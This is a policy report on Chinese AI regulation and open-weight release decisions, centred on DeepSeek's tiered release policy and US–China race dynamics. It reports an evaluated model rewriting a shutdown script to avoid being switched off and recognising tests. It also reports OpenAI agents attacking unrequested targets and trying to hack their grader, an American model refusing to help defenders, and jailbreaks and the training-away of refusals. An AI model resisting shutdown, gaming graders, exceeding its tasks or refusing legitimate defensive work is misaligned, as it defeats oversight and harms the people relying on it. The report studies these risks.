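The domestic economy stayed weak. Year-on-year growth slowed from 5.4 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.5 percent in the last. In 2026 it was 5.0 percent in the first quarter, 4.3 percent in the second and 4.5 percent in the third, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* describes the government's growth target for 2026 as its lowest in decades. Property investment was falling about twice as fast as in the Catch-Up Era. But leaders could still find some good news. Xinhua reports that foreign trade rose by 18.8 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and urban unemployment stayed at 5.2 percent.

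Leaders' confidence in the technology is harder to judge. In March 2026, seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models were Chinese (Chen Changhua, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, 2026). But Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). In a September essay, China's state security minister named Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

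Policy moved in several directions at once.

| Field | Main events | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Use in industry | AI Plus targets; new guidelines on networks and computing; state finance | More promotion |
| Labels on AI content | Rules in force from September 2025; stricter enforcement in 2026 | Tighter |
| Companion chatbots | Binding rules in April 2026 | Tighter |
| Agents | National guidelines in May 2026; local subsidies | Both |
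| Liability for software | Court keeps the ordinary fault rule in September 2026 | Clearer, still light |
| Liability for cars and robots | Court applies product liability | Tighter in practice |
| Frontier risk | Framework 3.0; work on a safety benchmark | More guidance, few duties |
| General AI law | Left out of the State Council's 2025 plan; officials promise faster work in 2026 | Delayed, then revived |

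On the growth side, Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the industry ministry issued guidelines in June 2026 with 17 tasks for combining AI with communications networks. In October Caixin reported that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had made a batch of investments and that the state had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance, with AI among the priorities. This spending suggests that the government is not returning to the methods of the Crackdown Era.

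The May guidelines on agents are the clearest new step toward control outside the companion rules. The CAC and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to the user. State-led work on a safety benchmark for large models also began in July, according to Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The concerns he lists, such as data leaks and made-up facts, are mostly ordinary harms to users.

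The history of the general AI law is almost the opposite of what we would expect if China tightened control when it felt confident about its AI. In May 2025, only months after DeepSeek's success, the State Council published a legislative plan for the year that replaced the promised law with a general call for "legislative efforts for the healthy development of AI", according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), which reports that many observers took this as a pause. The pause was never complete, because the legislature kept AI legislation in its own plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500. Officials became more definite about the law in the second half of 2026, after American models had moved ahead again.

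How strongly 2026 counts against Singer and Sheehan's rule depends on what Chinese leaders believed. If they still thought Chinese AI was at the frontier, the rule's two factors diverged all year, and it made no testable prediction. If Mythos shook them as ChatGPT had, both factors were weak, and the rule predicted that Beijing would loosen control. Beijing loosened very little and added duties in several fields. The minister's reaction suggests this was because leaders saw ChatGPT as a product China lacked, but Mythos as a weapon that someone might use on a Chinese power grid. Falling behind in hacking ability is a reason to strengthen security at home as well as to catch up.

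Policy also had causes other than growth and technological confidence. In November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC told reporters that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and used them to argue for common standards and warnings between countries, Sina Finance reports. Chen Changhua's commentary gives worries about jobs as a reason for the cautious tone of the new Five-Year Plan.

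### How much four eras can prove

Four periods would be a small sample even if all were clear cases. One is unfinished and the Go-Go Era fits the pattern awkwardly, which leaves one clear crackdown and one clear loosening. Singer and Sheehan also drew the periods' boundaries in hindsight.

The direction of Chinese policy is surprisingly hard to measure. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, compared pairs of government directives and asked whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one. In a check of 119 pairs, two trained experts usually agreed on whether a pair concerned the same policy. But in the 20 cases that both experts labelled as continuing, broadening or narrowing, they chose the same label only seven times. Chang and colleagues also used their method to map how the direction of Chinese AI policy changed from era to era between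 1980 and 2024. This map can't directly test whether policy swings between growth and control, because extra money and stricter obligations both count as broadening, so both kinds of era could show plenty of it.

Some policies also serve both growth and control. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2026) finds that local governments get AI companies to follow central objectives mainly through subsidies, with less coercion than outsiders assume. These subsidies help the companies grow and give officials influence over them.

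The larger difficulty for this report's question is that "control" in the rule mostly means control of information. Official attention to frontier risk grew while policy was loosening and kept growing afterwards, although it started from almost nothing and has produced few binding duties. In 2023, while officials were softening the generative AI rules, senior Chinese academics were beginning to warn about loss of control, and China sent representatives to the British AI safety summit that November. In July 2024, still in the Catch-Up Era, Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and TC260 released the first version of its Framework two months later. Around the time of DeepSeek's release, 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those that international developers had signed in Seoul.

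Political and security controls may diverge further as models become more capable. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have relaxed a little about chatbots because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. A forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. But one user with a chatbot's help may be enough to cause great damage in a cyberattack. So Beijing could reasonably ease its political tests while adding security tests, and a single scale from growth to control would show no change.

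### A steady accumulation of rules

Sheehan has also given a different account of the same history. His June 2026 article describes Chinese regulators as following a method they call "small, fast, flexible" (小快灵), in which they reuse the tools of one narrow rule in the next. They based the registration system for generative AI on the one for recommendation algorithms, and expanded the 2023 labelling duties for deepfakes into the broader labelling measures of 2025.

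On this account, regulators have kept adding rules whatever the state of the economy. The 2023 measures are the best evidence. Officials weakened the draft during the Catch-Up Era, a period of loosening, but Sheehan still considers the final version by far the most consequential of China's AI regulations. Some companies turned from generative AI to industrial uses after seeing the requirements. Officials also left the algorithm and deepfake rules in force, so although the new requirements were lighter than the CAC had first wanted, they still added to the total burden on a chatbot developer.

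The faster registrations of 2024 fit either account. Singer and Sheehan's 2025 paper associates them with growing confidence that companies could control their models' output. Sheehan's later article emphasises the regulators' experience. It says they had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, and that years of meetings with companies made their enforcement quicker and more reasonable. If experience was the main cause, the improvement should last even if the political mood changes, which would help China keep safety rules without slowing growth much.

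Sheehan also points out that China largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulation. He doesn't credit the rules for this and thinks talent, capital and computing power mattered far more. Still, if strict rules did so little to stop Chinese developers, leaders have less need to choose between growth and control than the cycle implies.

Accumulation explains the period since DeepSeek better than the cycle does, because officials added rules for AI companions, agents and labels in a weak economy while still supporting the industry. It explains changes of pace less well, such as the retreat between April and July 2023 or the disappearance of the AI law from the 2025 plan. Most likely, rules pile up over time and the economy affects how demanding each new one is. The general AI law would be a good test. Wang's plan to review existing experience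 first suggests that drafters will combine existing rules on registration, assessment and labelling, as accumulation would suggest. If growth is still weak when they publish a draft, the cycle implies that ministries and companies will get its heaviest duties cut before it passes.

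## Open-weight frontier models as the hardest case

Chinese regulators mostly control AI through the companies that run it as a service. Chinese developers also publish the weights of models close to the frontier far more readily than American companies do, and the growth plan benefits from this. The CAC can order a company to suspend a chatbot, but if a model with published weights turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

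### What China gains from open weights

Open weights suit China's AI Plus programme, help the country cope with foreign bans on computing exports, support its domestic chip industry and spread its technical standards to developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

The chip shortage makes open release attractive to companies too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a start-up with few advanced chips struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies can serve those users on their own chips. The attention from the release also helps the start-up find investors and staff.

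The best example of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models abroad is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. A government that cannot afford American services, or does not want to depend on them, has an obvious reason to try it.

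Most of the productivity gains, however, don't require the latest model. A steelworks that wants help scheduling repairs could probably use a six-month-old model. If Chinese developers held back the weights of their best models for a few months, China would mainly lose some prestige abroad, and start-ups would lose their best advertisement. Those losses are much smaller than the gains Beijing hopes for from AI in industry. The growth plan therefore depends much more on having good open models than on releasing the most capable ones immediately.

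### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts its own model can protect it by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running filters on its servers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

When someone downloads the weights, the filters stay on the company's servers. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can retrain the model to remove them. Lawfare, an American national security site, cited research from May 2026 showing that removing them is quick and easy. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, warns that a way around the safeguards keeps working once someone shares it, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

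A mistake is therefore permanent, though the harm depends on who uses the model. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. An attacker also needs the skill to find and exploit weaknesses. He is unsure whether any group already has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model. This is a fair point about sophisticated attacks, but it is less reassuring about smaller models, which run on cheaper machines, or about attackers who can rent what they need.

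Copies that people run at home also escape the CAC's political checks, but Webster doubts that this worries officials much. Identity checks and surveillance on Chinese platforms would still make it hard for a dissident to reach a large audience. If he is right, Beijing has little reason to stop open releases on political grounds, the part of *anquan* it enforces most strictly.

### Openness as a safety measure

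DeepSeek argues that open weights also make AI safer, because outsiders can inspect and test a model instead of relying on the developer's word. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its patients' data in-house and can continue working if a supplier fails. Defenders can adapt the model to their own systems, which reduces dependence on a few closed services.

These benefits are strongest in cybersecurity, because a bank can use a local model to search its own code for flaws without showing the code to another company. But attackers get the same model, so a few months' head start on a hosted version would help the bank more than a simultaneous release. The argument is much weaker in biology, because nobody can fix human bodies the way a programmer fixes software.

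Inspection has a similar limit, because researchers who find a dangerous flaw in an open model can warn the developer, but the developer can correct only the next version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open models support research and spread access to powerful tools, but argues that developers should release weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

The case for withholding a new model depends largely on how much danger it adds beyond that of models anyone can already download. Withholding a model achieves little if a stronger one is freely available. DeepSeek has based its release policy on this comparison.

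### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek used to publish little about safety. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a report that the company had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks and not shared the results. Three months later, Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company appeared to have released its V3.2 model without any safety testing. Both could be true, because outsiders can't tell whether a company tested a model in secret or didn't test it at all.

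The policy, a 12-page summary of internal rules, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that evaluators ask the same three questions about each risk: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

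They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models that companies offer only as controlled services. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

- L1: The model is below the strongest open-weight model. Once it passes the ordinary safety assessment, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is still below the frontier. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release, and consider releasing the weights in stages. Its ethics committee must explicitly approve.
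- L3: The model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has recorded a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. The committee must approve here too.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns the tiers separately for each risk area because a model with an average overall score may still be the best at one dangerous task. The company also approves the hosted service and the weights separately. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reports that every model the company plans to open must be tested in all four areas without the service filters.

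Those tests are closer to real use of downloaded weights than tests of the website would be. But the model can still refuse after the filters are removed, so the tests don't cover the worst case. A stricter test would also train away the refusals, as a determined attacker would, and then measure what the model can do.

The safety margin is harder to assess from outside. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for top-tier models. Evaluators must record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release adds to the risk, on its own and cumulatively. If they find the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according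 to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says the members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release. That separation is sensible, but the committee includes people whose jobs depend on launching products.

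DeepSeek also has to publish a statement with each model, naming the risk areas it covered, summarising the test results and explaining the decision to release. This may be the most useful part of the policy, because it gives outside researchers something to check, and they would notice if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

### An invented model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called Heron. The scores below are invented, and DeepSeek's evaluators would rely on judgement more than on a single number. A higher score means a greater ability to cause that kind of harm.

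| Risk area | Strongest open model | Best closed model | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 50 | 80 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 30 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve Heron as a hosted service fairly easily. Filters could stop many manipulative messages, and staff could ban a customer who produced thousands of them.

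Releasing the weights would require more, because those filters would not go with them. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek would have to complete the red-line analysis and persuade its committee that the safeguards inside the model were good enough. For manipulation, it would need to show a safety margin as well. If it could not, it would have to keep the weights private, even though Heron is unremarkable in biology and loss of control.

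DeepSeek could also train a version that is worse at manipulation. If that version scored 60, it would fall into L2, and the committee could approve its weights under the lighter conditions. The policy therefore gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to remove a dangerous ability, provided that users can't easily train it back in.

### A threshold that rivals can move

If a rival publishes an open model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, Heron's score stays at 70, but it moves from L2 to L1 because it is no longer as capable as the strongest open model. Similarly, if a new closed model scores 80 for manipulation, Heron moves from L3 to L2. The comparison is always with today's models, so DeepSeek can meet an easier standard by waiting for its competitors to release stronger models.

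This is reasonable for a single company. DeepSeek would lose users by withholding Heron while a more dangerous model was available to everyone, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone. But *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If they all adopted DeepSeek's tiers, each would have to pass the L2 review before releasing a model more capable than existing open ones. If one did not, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them, because once it released such a model, the others could release comparable ones after only an ordinary assessment.

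Two models with similar scores may also carry different risks, because one that runs on an office computer is available to far more attackers than one that needs a data centre. DeepSeek's requirement to record the cumulative effect of releases could address this, but only if its evaluators are willing to hold back a model that seems harmless compared with its rivals.

L3 may rarely apply while Chinese models are behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and Webster puts the usual estimate for leading Chinese models at roughly six months. A model can lag overall but reach the frontier in one risk area, as Heron does. Still, DeepSeek will probably most often have to decide whether a model is L1 or L2.

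Unlike the rest of the policy, the red lines do not have to change with the competition. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The consultancy Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote that framework, which is voluntary and separate from TC260's Framework.

The laboratory tested real models against version 1.0 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its method considers where people use a model, who might use it to cause harm, and which abilities would let them do so. It covers seven areas of risk, with red lines for intolerable risk and yellow lines as early warnings. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment under the same title because models' abilities were changing quickly.

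Under this method, DeepSeek needs separate approvals because a model can write attack code equally well on DeepSeek's website and on a criminal's server, but nobody monitors its use on the criminal's server. A red line based only on ability would not account for that difference.

### What outside tests have found

DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of its flagship model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 25 November, eight days before the release policy. Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. It tested the model through an online connection, with and without guardrails (filters and other protections around the model). It compared the model with its April predecessor and with Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 from the Beijing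 company Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

They found that DeepSeek's model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also did better than people on some biology tests and could help with laboratory problems. In all five areas tested, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models.

In the most widely reported result, the model rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Those figures do not measure how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, which may have changed its behaviour, and advised caution in reading the results. It also judged that the model had limited ability to copy itself or act secretly over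 long periods. For now, the shutdown result is better evidence that DeepSeek's training leaves a problem for the guardrails to catch than that the model could escape human control.

The findings on deliberate attacks are more worrying. When testers kept adapting their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails. The evaluators did not retrain the model, so their tests may also understate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

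On DeepSeek's own scale, this model would probably have been L1 in every area, so the new policy might not have delayed the release of its weights. Yicai Global and 刘 describe the tiers by capability, and this model was less capable than its rivals. 程 describes L1 by risk, which would allow evaluators to count weak safeguards against a model. Concordia AI warns that a model with lower dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk once people use it. How DeepSeek's evaluators interpret the tiers may therefore matter more than what the committee does at L2.

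Other evaluators had already found similar weaknesses. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on requests related to weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and even attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. One published method developed for the previous model worked unchanged. Concordia AI says safety has improved substantially since the April version, so DeepSeek may have fixed some of these weaknesses by August.

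The evidence on how well Chinese models can hack is mixed. Webster describes an analysis by the American and British governments that rated leading Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber ability. But RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Both could be right, since finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Even so, a model that finds flaws well could help an attacker who already knows how to exploit them. The government analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks.

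Weak safety practice is also common outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral. Concordia AI, which monitors many models on its own platform, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

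### Limits at other Chinese companies

MiniMax went further than publishing a policy when it introduced its M4 model in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. Its own tests had shown that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes, find serious unknown flaws in widely used software and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

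Attackers who download the weights could train away these restrictions if MiniMax only taught the public model to refuse. If MiniMax instead left the skills out of the model, attackers would have to rebuild them. Giving only Chinese institutions full access also protects a national advantage, so the arrangement is not purely a safety measure.

Moonshot has taken a narrower step by curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence, Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October. In September, the newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, the approach that DeepSeek now has to consider for L2 models. A staged release gives testers time to find problems before the weights are public, but it offers little protection afterwards.

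Companies may keep a model closed for reasons other than safety, as Alibaba's record suggests. Earlier in 2026 it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing the weights of its top models and asked outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue. In December it published the weights of another, smaller model. Ma reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced new safety restrictions to curb misuse, without giving details, so it isn't clear how much either company has given up.

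### Who checks, and what a company loses by waiting

Most of these limits are voluntary. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers signed an industry pledge to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their systems and be more open about safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The pledge did not lead to much publication. The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine of those had them by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Some companies may have tested in private, and many of the releases came before the pledge.

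The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) noted that Chinese companies' binding duties to label AI content and report incidents give them stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some measures. Those duties do not cover whether a developer may publish the weights of a dangerous model. Framework 3.0 has red lines for open models, but they are not binding. At DeepSeek, the people who make that decision are mostly its own staff. Breaking the policy could damage the company's reputation, but only if someone found out.

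The commercial drawbacks of caution are easier to see. A start-up that delays releasing its weights may lose developers to a rival and has to serve more of its users on its own scarce chips. It may also lose investors' attention just when it needs money for the next model. A cloud giant such as Alibaba loses less because it has more chips and can earn money from a closed model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that companies were trying various ways to profit from open models, but that it was uncertain whether these would last. If these ways of making money fail, more companies may close their best models for reasons unrelated to safety.

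A common rule would remove much of this disadvantage, at least among Chinese companies. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), thinks Beijing may decide that the most advanced models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. RANE reports that in July 2026 officials and AI companies discussed possible export limits or licences for advanced models, which might have covered open weights. China had introduced new AI export controls by late October, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter, they did not mean the end of open weights. Export controls are also an awkward way to restrict dangerous models. They are good at keeping valuable technology from foreigners, but a model can be dangerous without being valuable to a rival, and the attacker may be in China.

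A better-suited safety rule would require every Chinese developer to test its strongest models with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights. The Jamestown Foundation expects Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open models, which could take this form. Officials would need to set some limits that do not rise with each new release, or the rule would have the same weakness as DeepSeek's tiers. They would also need evaluators who do not depend on the developer for funding; DeepSeek has so far chosen and paid its own.

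## Whether rivalry with the United States forces a choice

A common testing rule would stop careful Chinese developers from losing ground to careless ones at home, but it would not bind American companies. Many people in both countries therefore think that neither can afford to be careful alone. Their argument runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a lasting economic or military advantage.
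2. Caution costs time, because a developer that tests a model for longer releases it later.
3. The rival will not slow down.
4. So neither country can afford caution, even if both would prefer a slower race.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this even though he wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December 2026 he said that American companies should pause only if China did too, and called the chances of that "very low" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

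### A worked example

Suppose China and the United States each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. If both choose the same pace, each gains 6 points from AI (the numbers are invented). If only one goes fast, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Either country therefore gains 4 more points by going fast, whatever the other does.

Going fast also risks an accident. Each country that goes fast causes expected damage of 6, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In one version of the example, all of that damage falls on the country that caused it, while in the other the two countries share it equally. The table gives China's result first and the American result second.

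| Choices | Accident hurts only its maker | Accident hurts both |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| China fast, US careful | 4, 2 | 7, −1 |
| China careful, US fast | 2, 4 | −1, 7 |
| Both fast | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If an accident hurts only the country that causes it, China should be careful. Its payoff is then 6 instead of 4 when the United States is careful, and 2 instead of 0 when the United States is not. The same is true for the United States, so both countries choose caution even without a treaty or trust.

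If the two countries share the damage, China does better by going fast, because it gets 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival and 0 instead of −1 against a fast one. The United States has the same incentive, so both go fast and get 0, when each could have had 6 if both had been careful. The total damage is the same as before, but each country now suffers only 3 of the 6 it causes, which is less than the 4 it gains from speed.

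A danger to both countries therefore doesn't automatically make either one careful. Whether a country is careful depends on how much of the harm it causes falls on itself. If every fast developer did 6 units of harm to each country instead of 3, caution would again be the better choice for both.

In an intermediate case, suppose one runaway system would do 6 points of damage to each country, and a second would raise the total only to 7 because the first had already done most of the harm. China should then copy its rival. If the United States is careful, China gets 6 from caution and 4 from speed. If the United States moves fast, China gets −4 from caution and −1 from speed. China's choice depends on what it expects the Americans to do, so inspections and reliable information could change the outcome.

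The example leaves out a lot. It treats each country as one person choosing once, although many companies and agencies make decisions every few months and can respond to each other. It assumes both sides start from the same position and know the odds of an accident. It also ignores other countries, which would share the harm without a say.

For China, the most important distinction is between two policies that "fast" can describe: building the most capable model, and putting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, as the AI Plus programme aims to do. If a badly tested system fails in a Chinese power grid, most of the damage is in China, so Beijing has good reason to test it whatever Washington does. A model that escapes human control or helps criminals attack banks can do damage anywhere. Rivalry is therefore a much better excuse for neglecting the risks of the most capable models than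 for neglecting safety in AI Plus.

### Whether China needs to be ahead

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also doubts that a slightly better model would matter more than manufacturing, energy, engineers or alliances.

His questions are especially hard to answer for anyone who claims that China needs the lead, because China's growth plan depends mainly on getting good models into wide use. Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. A factory that gets a new ability eight months late loses eight months of benefit, but it can still use it for years afterwards.

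Chinese leaders seem to see it this way too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what four specialists learned around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. One of them, Kristy Loke, concludes that Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. Another, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that Chinese labs see AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several.

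Chinese AI companies have stronger reasons to race than China does. Graylin reports that text models and general assistants earn little in China, so labs increasingly depend on foreign customers, who can choose an American model instead. A start-up may therefore need to stay near the frontier to survive.

The case for a lasting advantage is also stronger than it was a year ago. Amodei says that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this continues, an eight-month gap could widen until the follower can't close it, and the leader might gain military or hacking abilities that the follower can't counter.

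China would still need good defences more than it would need the most advanced AI. According to Graylin and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because an American model had refused to help. So a model behind the frontier can help defend against a more advanced one, though a single incident can't show how far behind the defender's model could be.

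### What chip controls do to training and testing

Caution slows a lab down more when chips are scarce, because the lab can't train its next model on chips it is using to test the current one. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese developers therefore still trained most of their frontier models on Nvidia Blackwell or similar chips, through partners outside China. Developers that use domestic chips spend extra engineering time adapting their models to the hardware.

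Huawei has responded with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 of its chips to work like one large computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to increase training capacity. It does much less to lower the cost of each answer a model gives. That is a drawback for AI Plus, which depends on cheap everyday use.

The United States has now also restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power overseas. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The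 rule doesn't ban all such supply, so the delay depends on how many licences officials grant and how well they enforce the rule.

Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that these controls make AI less safe, because a lab without enough computing power is more likely to cut corners. They said the United States would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. The first claim is plausible, but they also want the chips for other reasons.

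More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing. Graylin himself reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. A lab with those priorities and twice the chips would probably train a larger model. A chip shortage also can't explain why so few Chinese companies publish the safety tests they have already run, since publishing takes almost no computing power. Figures on how labs divided their chips between training and testing before and after November would be better evidence than either side's claims.

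Slower releases could help safety if labs used the extra months for testing. They would also give American companies a longer lead, and so more room to be careful. But Graylin thinks tightening the controls further would achieve less and less, because Chinese labs have adapted their working methods to them. He cites projections in the US Congress that China will make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Any extra time the controls provide for caution is therefore temporary, and the resentment they cause may last longer.

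### The calls to slow down

Amodei first called for slower development on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried about recursive self-improvement and about the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

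He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and set up ways to check that everyone complied. Companies could keep training models but would leave enough time to make each one safe.

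Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the American government for regulation. In November Amodei proposed legislation with audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In early December Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

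Amodei also wanted to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He hopes a slowdown will give safety research an extra year or two, which is longer than China's lag. If American companies slowed down that much on their own, they would probably lose their lead, so he needs China either to agree to slow down or to have too few chips to catch up.

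### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry took the essay as new evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan points out that the ministry treated a company head's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times looked for a commercial motive, noting that the essay came out a day after news that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic was also buying enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenAI had just released a new model. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said that more tests and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves", because large companies can absorb the cost.

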